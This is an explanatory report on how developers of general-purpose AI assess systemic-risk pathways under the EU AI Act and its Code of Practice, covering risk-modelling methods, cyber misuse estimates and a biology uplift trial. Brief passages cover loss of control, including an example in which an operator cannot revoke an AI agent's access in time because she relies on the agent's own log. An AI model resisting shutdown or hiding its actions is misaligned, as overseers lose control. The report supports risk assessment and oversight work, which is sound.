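# Finding systemic-risk pathways for general-purpose AI from published research, rival models and trend forecasts

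## What a systemic-risk pathway is and what counts as model-independent evidence

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and interpreting images, and that other companies can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires the developers of the most capable of these models to work out how their models could cause harm on a very large scale, and to reduce that risk. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

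Much of the evidence for such an assessment comes from testing the model, but testing doesn't cover everything that determines the risk. Whether a model's skill at attacking computer systems leads to a blackout also depends on who wants to cause one, what tools those people already have, how well utilities defend themselves and how soon a stronger model arrives. For evidence on these questions, developers look to published research, records of past incidents, the capabilities of rival models, and forecasts of computing power, algorithmic efficiency and energy use. The EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the Act, calls this "model-independent information", though its first draft used the term "model-agnostic evidence".

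### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many kinds of downstream product. Such models are typically trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting some parts of the data from others. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, gives the rule of thumb used by the Commission's AI Office. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

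The Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A systemic risk must meet three further conditions. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on the model and the people who use their products.

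High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. If a model writes fluent phishing emails but much weaker models write them equally well, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, however much damage phishing does. A risk can also leave the category over time. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, mentions both the state of the art and society's adaptation to more advanced models as reasons why the set of models with systemic risk may change. A developer therefore cannot determine whether a risk counts as systemic by testing only its own model, because the definition requires a comparison with other developers' models.

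### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Regulators need some way to sort models before anyone has made that comparison. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, which assessors judge with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. A model also belongs there if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total, a hundred times the AI Office's indicator for a general-purpose model.

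To rebut the presumption, a provider has to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite its size (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

The threshold itself rests on reasoning from outside any particular model, and it works only to the extent that training compute predicts capability across models. Under Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The recital also provides for adjustments as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and Article 51 gives the Commission the power to make them.

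By July 2025, the independent chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought an adjustment was due. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had drafted on the assumption that some 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. Their suggestions included a higher threshold, a quick procedure for contesting the presumption, and thresholds based on capability. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended many other parts of the Act on that date but left the definitions of general-purpose model and systemic risk unchanged.

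### The duties and the Code of Practice

The European Union's *Article 55* gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
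- to track, document and report serious incidents;
- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure against cyberattack.

Providers must also notify the Commission that they have such a model. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model does not automatically take on all these duties, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines.

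Article 55 covers model evaluation in its own point but does not mention literature reviews, rival models or forecasts. The general duty to assess risk covers evidence from sources other than the model only by implication, whereas the Code explicitly requires such evidence.

Independent experts wrote the Code with input from hundreds of people in industry, academia and civil society, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The duties themselves are compulsory, so a provider that does not follow the Code, and has no harmonised European standard to follow, must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. In September 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic,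 Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not on the list.

### Pathway, source, scenario and tier

Four terms carry most of the Code's method, and one invented case is enough to show them. A criminal gang with little technical skill wants to extort money from a regional electricity distributor. Things might go like this:

1. The gang gets an AI model to help, in spite of the model's safeguards.
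2. The model finds an unknown flaw in the control software that the distributor runs.
3. The model writes working attack code for the flaw.
4. The gang breaks in before the software's maker ships a repair.
5. The gang cuts the power to a whole region, and hospitals and water pumps stop when their backup fuel runs out.

This chain is a pathway. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, has the fullest definition: a "series of interconnected events, conditions, or factors that lead to the manifestation of risks". The glossary of the final text has no separate entry for the word. It survives there inside the definition of systemic risk modelling, a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk from a model might materialise. (The drafters note that many people call this threat modelling, and that they avoided the phrase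 because it has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.)

A risk source is a factor that might give rise to a systemic risk, alone or together with others. The Code's appendix sorts sources into the model's capabilities, its propensities, and a mixed group of affordances and circumstances. Steps 2 and 3 of the blackout depend on a capability, offensive cyber skill. Step 1 depends partly on how easily an attacker can remove the model's guardrails, and partly on a propensity the Code calls lawlessness, a tendency to act without reasonable regard for legal duties. Steps 4 and 5 depend on how fragile the surroundings are and on the balance between attackers and defenders, which in the Code includes the number and motivation of malicious actors. Testing the model can't measure factors such as how many gangs want to attack electricity companies.

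The glossary's definition of a scenario is circular: a scenario in which a systemic risk might materialise. One workable reading is that the scenario sets the particulars (the type of gang, the type of distributor, a cold January) and the pathway is the causal chain that runs through them. If a hostile state's intelligence service replaces the gang, the scenario changes, but steps 2 to 5 of the pathway can stay largely the same. Signatories must develop scenarios for every systemic risk they identify and base their risk modelling on them.

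Risk tiers are the levels a developer uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In the final Code, they must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, though developers may add propensities, risk estimates and other metrics. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. For the blackout, a developer might set the first tier at explaining known flaws, the second at writing attack code for published flaws, and the third at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended industrial software without expert help. A signatory whose model has reached the second tier must also estimate when its models will reach the third.

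Tiers of this kind closely track steps 2 and 3 but barely reflect the rest of the pathway. If the number of capable gangs doubles, or distributors halve the time they need to install repairs, the risk changes but the model stays on the same tier. Under the December draft, developers could also have defined tiers by harmful scenarios, expected harm or expected scale of use. The tiers in the final text are easier to measure but lose some of that connection to real-world conditions. Developers can restore it by including risk estimates in their tiers, but the Code does not require them to.

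### From "model-agnostic" to "model-independent"

The Code has called for outside evidence since its first draft, though the drafters changed the name for this evidence, its definition and the list of methods. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) covers pathways in Sub-Measure 9.1 and evidence in Sub-Measure 10.1. The December draft covers them in Measures 8.1 and 10.1 respectively, and the final text in Measures 3.3 and 3.1.

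| | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Model-agnostic evidence | Model-independent evidence | Model-independent information |
| Definition | None | Evidence that a developer can collect without access to a specific model | Information not tied to a specific model that can inform assessment and mitigation across several |
| Methods | Literature reviews; analysis of competitors and open-source projects; trend forecasts; participatory methods; optional work on scaling laws | Literature reviews; market analyses; historical incident data; trend forecasts; participatory methods | Web searches; literature reviews; market analyses; reviews of training data; incident data; trend forecasts; expert interviews or panels; lay interviews, surveys and other participatory research |
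| Numerical target | None | Two forms of evidence per report, for the highest risk tier | None |

In November the drafters wanted signatories to identify the pathways from their model to each systemic risk and the probability of the risk materialising along them. In December they moved risk estimation into a separate measure. The first draft's list of methods included scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size or training compute, but the two later lists do not. All three lists include trend forecasts. The first draft's examples were algorithmic efficiency, compute use and energy use, and the drafters added data availability in December.

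The December target was an average of two "model-independent forms of evidence" behind the highest risk tier in a Model Report, the document in which a developer justifies a release to the AI Office. It was one of many proposed performance indicators, all of which the drafters marked as preliminary. Dropping it was little loss, because a developer could have met it with a hurried literature review and a quick look at competitors' benchmark scores. The AI Office could not have learned from a count of methods whether either one bears on a step of the pathway. The same draft did propose indicators of quality for tests of the model, for instance that 80% of the evaluations for the highest tier should be state of the art.

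The final text no longer sets a number. Instead, signatories "will gather" model-independent information relevant to each systemic risk, with a breadth and depth appropriate to that risk. The final text also drops the qualifier "where applicable", which appeared in both drafts. The eight methods are examples, so a signatory may choose among them or use others, but it must still gather the information.

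One of the eight methods, checking training data for signs of poisoning (text or images planted to corrupt the model), does not fit the final definition. A developer that checks its own training data usually learns only about the model it trained on those data. The method also fits badly with the idea behind the December definition, that the evidence should be available to people without privileged access, because developers seldom give outsiders access to their full training sets. Checks of training data fit more naturally elsewhere in the Code. The security appendix recommends checking training data for tampering as a protection against sabotage, and model evaluators are to receive relevant training data as part of their background information.

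This is partly defensible because many developers draw on the same public web crawls, and a poisoned page in one crawl could affect several models at once. A study of a shared dataset is therefore fully model-independent, but it makes more sense to file a review of the final data mixture used to train one model with the evidence about that model.

Market analyses are also a borderline case. Read literally, information about what a rival's model can do is tied to a specific model, though not the one under assessment. The December wording handled this case better, at least if "a specific model" meant the developer's own. The sensible reading of the final text emphasizes its second half, the usefulness of the information across several models, and on that reading a competitor's results qualify.

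### Where the final Code uses the evidence

Outside evidence enters at the first step, when signatories identify risks under Measure 2.1. Four risks are on every signatory's list regardless of what the evidence shows:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model helps to enable attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
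- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, as in the blackout case;
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The list was longer in November 2024, when it had six entries, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. By December the drafters had merged automated AI research with the loss of human oversight, and in the final text discrimination is only an example to consider.

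For risks beyond the four, signatories compile their own candidates from broad types such as risks to public health or to fundamental rights. They consider model-independent information, what they know about their own and similar models, and what the AI Office or its scientific panel has told them. Then they examine the nature and sources of each candidate and decide which are systemic. This is probably the step where outside evidence has the most influence and where gaps in it do the most harm. If nobody has studied a risk, recorded an incident or projected a trend that points to it, a developer has little reason to list it, and an unlisted risk gets no scenario, evaluation or tier. The drafters tried to reduce this problem with a recital on the precautionary principle, which says signatories should extrapolate current adoption rates and research trajectories when they identify risks.

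Under Measure 3.2, model-independent information must also inform the design of model evaluations. In the blackout case, evaluators would use published research on industrial control systems to decide what sort of software to test the model on, and records of earlier attacks to decide what help to give it. The choice of help matters because an appendix to the Code requires evaluators to match the skill with which the relevant misusers could draw out the model's capabilities, and evaluators can only learn how skilled real gangs are from evidence outside the model.

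Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model each risk, taking into account everything they gathered during identification and analysis. Under Measure 3.4, they then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in words or numbers, as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. Tests can suggest how often the model would succeed at steps 2 and 3. Estimating how often gangs would try, how long flaws stay unpatched and how many people would lose power requires model-independent evidence. A tenfold error in the number of attempts distorts the estimate as much as a tenfold error in the model's success rate.

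Outside evidence is also available before training begins, when there is no model to test. The December draft focused assessment at that stage on preparation, forecasting and security. Under the final Code, a developer runs light evaluations during development and a full assessment before release, so for the earliest decisions, such as how large a model to train, it still has to rely on earlier models and outside evidence.

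The Code requires evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation to be at least state of the art, and evaluations must also be valid inside and outside the test setting and reproducible by others. Measure 3.1, which covers model-independent information, has no such requirement. This is surprising given how much rests on that information. A signatory whose benchmark has a known flaw can expect the AI Office to ask about rigour, but one whose literature search missed half the relevant papers only has to argue that the search was "appropriate".

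## How a pathway is built and where outside evidence enters it

The Code lets signatories choose their risk-modelling method. Published methods borrow heavily from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers have estimated the odds of rare accidents for decades. These methods follow much the same sequence. The modeller chooses a harm, writes a scenario that leads to it, splits the scenario into steps, assigns a number to each step, combines the numbers, and identifies which matter most. The modeller needs outside evidence from the start, before assigning any numbers.

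### From a harm to a chain of steps

Choosing a harm to model also means choosing a unit to measure it in. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, measure cyber harm in US dollars. Most of them work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management. Dollars make a ransom payment comparable with a week of lost production, but they are a poor measure of patient deaths caused by a power cut at a hospital.

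A scenario then specifies who attacks, whom they attack and how. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues took these categories from existing classifications, such as a five-level scale of attackers from the think tank RAND that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. The categories gave 560 combinations, far too many to model. The team dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence contractors, and favoured those seen in past attacks.

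Outside evidence first shapes the result at this step, and it introduces a bias. The paper concedes that its selection leans towards familiar attacks and could miss an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of worm. It treats this as acceptable because it looks only twelve months ahead. That is a fair defence for an estimate of next year's losses, but a weaker one for a developer under the Code, who is supposed to look for risks that have no record yet.

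The modeller splits the scenario into steps until an expert could plausibly estimate each one. Small steps are easier to match to a particular test, and they show where a defence would help most, but they also reduce accuracy. An expert who judges whether a state could get into a network draws on everything she knows about how states do it. If she has to judge five sub-steps instead, she may picture one route for the second and another for the fourth, and the combined estimate is then for an attack that nobody would carry out. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when there are good data on its outcome but not on its inner workings. They also leave out steps that help an attacker but aren't necessary.

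### Four ways to draw a pathway

A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and their probabilities multiply. An OR gate joins alternatives. If a gang can break in through a software flaw with probability 0.2 or with a stolen password with probability 0.3, and the two are independent, at least one works with probability 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.44. Fault trees suit a well-defined outcome with several routes to it. Engineers use them to find the smallest sets of failures that can cause the accident, which the nuclear industry calls minimal cut sets.

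Event trees run forwards from a single starting event. For example, after a gang breaks into an electricity distributor's network, staff either notice within the hour or they don't, and then the backup controls either work or fail. Each branch ends in a different amount of damage, from a false alarm to a week without power, so event trees are useful for assessing severity.

A bow-tie diagram combines the two. The event to be avoided, such as the gang gaining control of the switches, sits in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The modeller draws safeguards across the lines connecting these to the event, with prevention on the left and recovery on the right. Bow-ties show managers clearly which safeguards exist and who is responsible for them, but they are poor at showing that one stolen administrator password could defeat four safeguards at once.

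In a Bayesian network, each node is an event or a quantity, and an arrow means that the probability of one node depends on the state of another. One node for the attackers' skill can feed into five steps of an attack, so that a skilled gang is more likely to succeed at each, and new evidence about one node changes the estimates for the others. However, the modeller has to estimate more probabilities. Murray and colleagues chose Bayesian networks with small fault trees inside them. For simplicity, they left out the usual allowance for routes that the modeller has not thought of, so their model treats an attack by any such route as impossible.

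### Putting numbers on the chain

For misuse by people, the basic formula is:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × harm per success

Each p is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the steps before it have succeeded. In a smaller version of the blackout case, gangs attack local electricity distributors, and a successful attack costs EUR 5 million. All the numbers below are invented.

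| Input | First case | Second case | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 100 | 300 | Outside: police and security-industry reports |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 2 | Outside: records of past campaigns |
| The model helps despite its safeguards | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tests of the model |
| The model finds a flaw and writes working attack code | 0.2 | 0.4 | Tests of the model, with rival models as a first guess |
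| The group breaks in before a repair and cuts the power | 0.1 | 0.1 | Mostly outside: repair times and the state of defences |
| Harm per success | EUR 5 million | EUR 5 million | Outside: costs of past outages |
| Expected yearly harm | EUR 10 million | EUR 60 million | |

In the first case, 200 attempts a year each succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, which gives two blackouts. In the second, a better model doubles the chance of working attack code and attracts 200 more groups, so 600 attempts each succeed with probability 0.02 and cause twelve blackouts, six times the harm. A developer who only tested the model would see the chance of working code double and expect EUR 20 million of harm. The other EUR 40 million comes from the growth in the number of groups.

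The formula gives an average, which doesn't show how inputs move together. Suppose the safeguards fail because of one trick that spreads among the gangs. Then in half of all years every group gets past them and harm is EUR 20 million, and in the other half it is zero. The average is still EUR 10 million, but no single year's harm is close to that. The average itself can also be wrong if each input is averaged separately. If the two cases in the table are equally likely, the expected harm is EUR 35 million, but putting the average number of groups (200) and the average chance of working code (0.3) into the formula gives EUR 30 million. That calculation leaves out the fact that more gangs turn up when the model is better.

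The last stage is to find which inputs matter most. When the inputs are simply multiplied together, doubling any one doubles the result, so their ranking depends on how uncertain each one is. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 30 to 300, harm in the first case ranges from EUR 3 million to EUR 30 million. If the chance of breaking in before a repair is between 0.08 and 0.12, harm ranges only from EUR 8 million to EUR 12 million. The developer should then spend its next month of research on criminal groups. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses the term "bottleneck analysis" for the related exercise of finding the step where a defence would best disrupt the attack or where AI would help the attacker most.

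### SaferAI's nine cyber risk models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to spying on a government by a top-tier state. In between are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. They paired the ransomware and sabotage scenarios by target size to check whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger targets.

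For each scenario, the researchers first estimated a baseline, the yearly harm if attackers got no useful help from AI. The difference between this and the harm with AI is the marginal risk. The published example is a ten-person gang that breaks into smaller companies through software flaws, steals their data, encrypts their systems and demands a ransom. Such gangs, called "affiliates", rent their ransomware from its makers. The researchers estimated there were about 700 affiliates, of which 200 were groups of the right size. They assumed that 40% of these attack companies of the right size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of the gangs still counted enter through software flaws. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

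They assumed 200 attempts per gang per year. This is more than the 150 they thought a gang could manage in its working hours, but less than the 350 they estimated from past attacks. They broke the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated that each attempt had a 6.4% chance of success. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The estimated total loss is 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

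Every input here is outside evidence, and much of it is thin. The ransom figure, for instance, starts from an average payment of $106,000 in a survey by the security company Sophos. The authors effectively treated this as a median and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier Sophos report, to get a mean of $550,000. They also assumed that 30% of victims pay, although Sophos had found a rate of at least 56%. As a check, they scaled their figures up to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year in ransoms, not far from the $813 million that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted worldwide for 2024. That makes a gross error less likely, though the scaling assumes that all affiliates earn about the same.

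The next step was to estimate how much AI changes each input. Nobody has data that link a test score to a number of criminals or a rate of success, so the estimates came from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study in the same line of work, justifies this approach on the grounds that AI lacks precedents and that the US nuclear regulator also relies on expert estimates. It expects that evaluations and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance, will eventually take over part of this work.

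The questions used tasks from two benchmarks to describe how capable a model was. Cybench has 40 hacking-contest puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For a given task, an expert had to imagine a model that could solve it and everything easier, but nothing harder, and then estimate an input such as the chance that the gang gets in. Each estimate included a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again, a procedure known as a modified Delphi study. Nine of the 43 people invited took part, and each was asked for 50 estimates, one for each of ten inputs at each of five benchmark tasks.

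This was so laborious that the human panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the output for implausible values. A simulation then combined the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and calculating the harm. It repeated these steps many thousands of times to get a distribution of harm.

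In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected harm, most of all for phishing by amateurs. A model able to solve every task in both benchmarks raised it further. No single input explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest driver. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI lowered the expected harm. The rationale from the simulated experts was that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. The paper also attributes part of the drop to a flaw in the procedure, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average.

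In the scenario that both panels estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. If the humans are nearer the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

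Some of the links to the benchmarks are also weak. The authors tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because that benchmark includes cryptography puzzles, but noted that ransoms may have little to do with either benchmark. They assumed that every attacker has full use of the AI model, with no safeguards, and left out defenders' responses. In the invented example above, ignoring safeguards would double the estimated harm.

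Even so, the design is useful to a developer that needs model-independent evidence. The experts judged hypothetical levels of capability, so their answers apply to any AI model that reaches those levels. A developer could look up a rival's published score, or a forecast of its own next model's score, and get an estimate before it had a model to test.

### The dispute over false precision

Critics of such numbers can point out that errors in the inputs multiply. If each of the six inputs in the invented example is too low by a factor of two, the result is too low by a factor of 64. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but nobody can count on that when the same experts supplied all the inputs. A figure like $102 million also looks like a measurement, so people will quote it without its range.

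For ransomware against smaller companies with AI at the level of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave a most likely yearly harm of about $103 million, with 90% of the results between $9 million and $1.75 billion. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom, and the human experts were even less certain. The range reflects only uncertainty about the model's inputs, and widening the range for each input would not account for a pathway that the modeller left out. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, experts dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the key values in them.

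The modellers accept most of this. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. They publish the numbers because they think numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree and refine the estimates together, which verbal assessments alone don't allow. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may have estimates a hundredfold apart without knowing it. If they give numbers, they can see, for example, that they agree about the gangs' skill but disagree about how many gangs there are.

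In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay flat, someone has to explain why. The paper also cites aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators could not enforce such a limit if manufacturers described the risk only in words.

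The argument about disagreement is convincing, and anyone can test it by reading the derivation of the ten gangs and objecting to a particular line. Proving a risk model wrong is harder than the paper suggests. The paper itself reports that ransom payments and recovery costs vary widely from year to year, so a predicted doubling would be indistinguishable from normal variation. If losses failed to rise, the modeller could also credit better defences, which the risk models leave out. Aviation engineers can draw on a long record of flights and failures, but AI has no comparable record yet.

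The expert review was checked directly once. Three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model were falsified, together with the reasons given for them, before the model went to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one reviewer, and catching a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

For now, these numbers are best used to find the steps where better evidence would help most. The paper also recommends using them to rank risks, but this needs some care because a quirk of the simulated experts helped make AI look beneficial in two scenarios. Developers who want to claim less precision can place each scenario in a matrix of likelihood and severity, with bands that span orders of magnitude. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that does this, and the Code accepts such a matrix.

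Whatever the format, someone other than the modeller should challenge the inputs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out how signatories should divide responsibility for systemic risk among oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It doesn't cover how to model a risk, but a sensible reading is that the assurance team should ask where inputs such as the ten gangs came from.

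### Loss of control and slow social harms

The formula works for ransomware because the attacks can be counted and the attackers have done it before. Loss of control has neither feature. One could count copies of a model instead of actors and working sessions instead of attempts, but there is no record of how often a session leads to a model that people can't shut down. There is also no baseline without AI for comparison. Murray and colleagues intend their method for all four of the risks on every signatory's list, including loss of control, but they acknowledge the missing baseline and have tested the method extensively only on cyberattacks.

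Diagrams can still help when there are no frequencies from which to estimate likelihood. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses a fault tree whose top event is a catastrophe caused by an AI far more capable than people. Below it are events, such as an attempt to build a first self-improving system, and conditions, such as whether some technology keeps that system safe. A tree like this shows which safeguards would all have to fail for the catastrophe to happen.

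Slow social harms fit even less well. Murray and colleagues do not claim to cover risks that build up through cascading effects, and they give disruption of the labour market as an example. Such disruption does not depend on a single attempt that succeeds or fails. Employers adopt a tool, workers retrain or leave, wages shift, and employers respond to the new wages. A product of probabilities cannot represent this loop. Harmful manipulation fits only in part, since a campaign to swing one election has actors, attempts and an outcome, but a gradual loss of trust in all news does not.

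System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, recognizes that an accident can happen while every part works as designed, because the system as a whole has lost control of some process. A fault tree, by contrast, usually traces an accident to something that broke. In STPA, the analyst first lists the losses to avoid, then draws who controls what and what information each controller gets back. The analyst then looks for control actions that would be unsafe in one of four ways: the action is not taken when it is needed; it is taken when it does harm; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or goes on too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen.

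Suppose an electricity distributor lets an AI agent reroute power during repairs, and an engineer can revoke its access. She might fail to revoke it because she sees only the log that the agent writes. She might revoke it too late because she needs a manager's approval. Or she might revoke it halfway through a switching sequence and leave part of the grid in a dangerous state, even though both she and the agent followed their instructions. Each of these failures leads to a design requirement, such as an independent log or a safe stopping point. The same kind of diagram can include regulators, employers and users, so it can also represent the feedback loops in slow social harms.

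STPA also uses outside evidence, but it relies less on counts of attackers than on studies of how well people supervise automated systems and accounts of operators who missed a warning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers and researchers have so far made little use of system safety engineering for the most advanced AI. One obstacle may be that STPA does not produce probabilities. A developer that uses it for loss of control still has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and may have little more than a reasoned judgement in words to offer for the likelihood.

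## What literature reviews and incident records contribute

A developer that wants firmer evidence than an expert's guess about one step of a pathway can look for studies of that step or records of it happening. The Code suggests both literature reviews and incident data but doesn't explain how to use either. Published studies can show how much a model changes someone's chance of success. Incident records rarely show this, but they sometimes reveal a pathway that nobody had thought to study.

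### Reviewing the literature one step at a time

Systematic reviews are most common in medicine, where a doctor who reads only a few famous trials can easily misjudge a drug. The reviewers write down their question and rules before they see the results, so that someone else could repeat the search and find the same studies.

In pathway analysis, each question has to match one step of the pathway. For example, a reviewer might ask how much a language model raises the chance that people without laboratory training complete a specific procedure, compared with the internet alone. This question specifies the people, the help they get, the comparison and the outcome, so the reviewer can tell whether a study answers it. "Do language models make biological attacks more likely?" is too broad for any study to answer. Getting the materials is a different step and needs its own question, probably with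 a different literature.

The search rules set the databases, search terms, date range and eligible kinds of study. For AI they should allow preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, because much of the field publishes that way. Ideally two people screen the results separately and note why they exclude a study. They then grade the remaining studies on whether the researchers assigned participants at random, whether the people judging the results knew who had used AI, whether there were enough participants, and who could have stopped publication.

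The reviewers extract an effect size and its uncertainty from each remaining study. A common effect size is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with help divided by the rate without it. If 10 of 100 people succeed alone and 15 of 100 succeed with a model, the ratio is 1.5. Reviewers of AI studies also need to record which models the participants used, which tools the models had, and whether the safeguards were on, because a chatbot tested in 2024 may since have been withdrawn, unlike aspirin, which is the same drug today as it was in a 1990 trial.

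A selective review cites the papers its authors know or like. This is quicker than a systematic review and can be a good way to collect ideas about what might go wrong, but it is a poor way to estimate a number. Many reviews fall somewhere between the two. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management in a structured way, but they describe their list of problems as illustrative rather than exhaustive. Such a list is fine for mapping open problems, but anyone who wants a success rate also needs to know what the search missed.

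If a systematic search finds no evidence on a step in the pathway, the developer should record the gap and widen its range of estimates for that step. It would be a mistake to set the effect of AI to zero because nobody has measured it.

### A trial of novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of how much language models help beginners with this kind of laboratory work. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet.

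For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together stood in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they produced was harmless. The researchers arranged for the models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, to be switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

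The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five people in the internet group and four in the group with models completed all three. These successes were too few to tell us much about the difference between the groups, so the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They had not planned this analysis in advance.

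| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, statistical model | | | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical single task, statistical model | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

In the statistical model, the best estimate is that AI multiplies the chance of success by about 1.4, and the probability that it helps with a typical task is about 86%. Every interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

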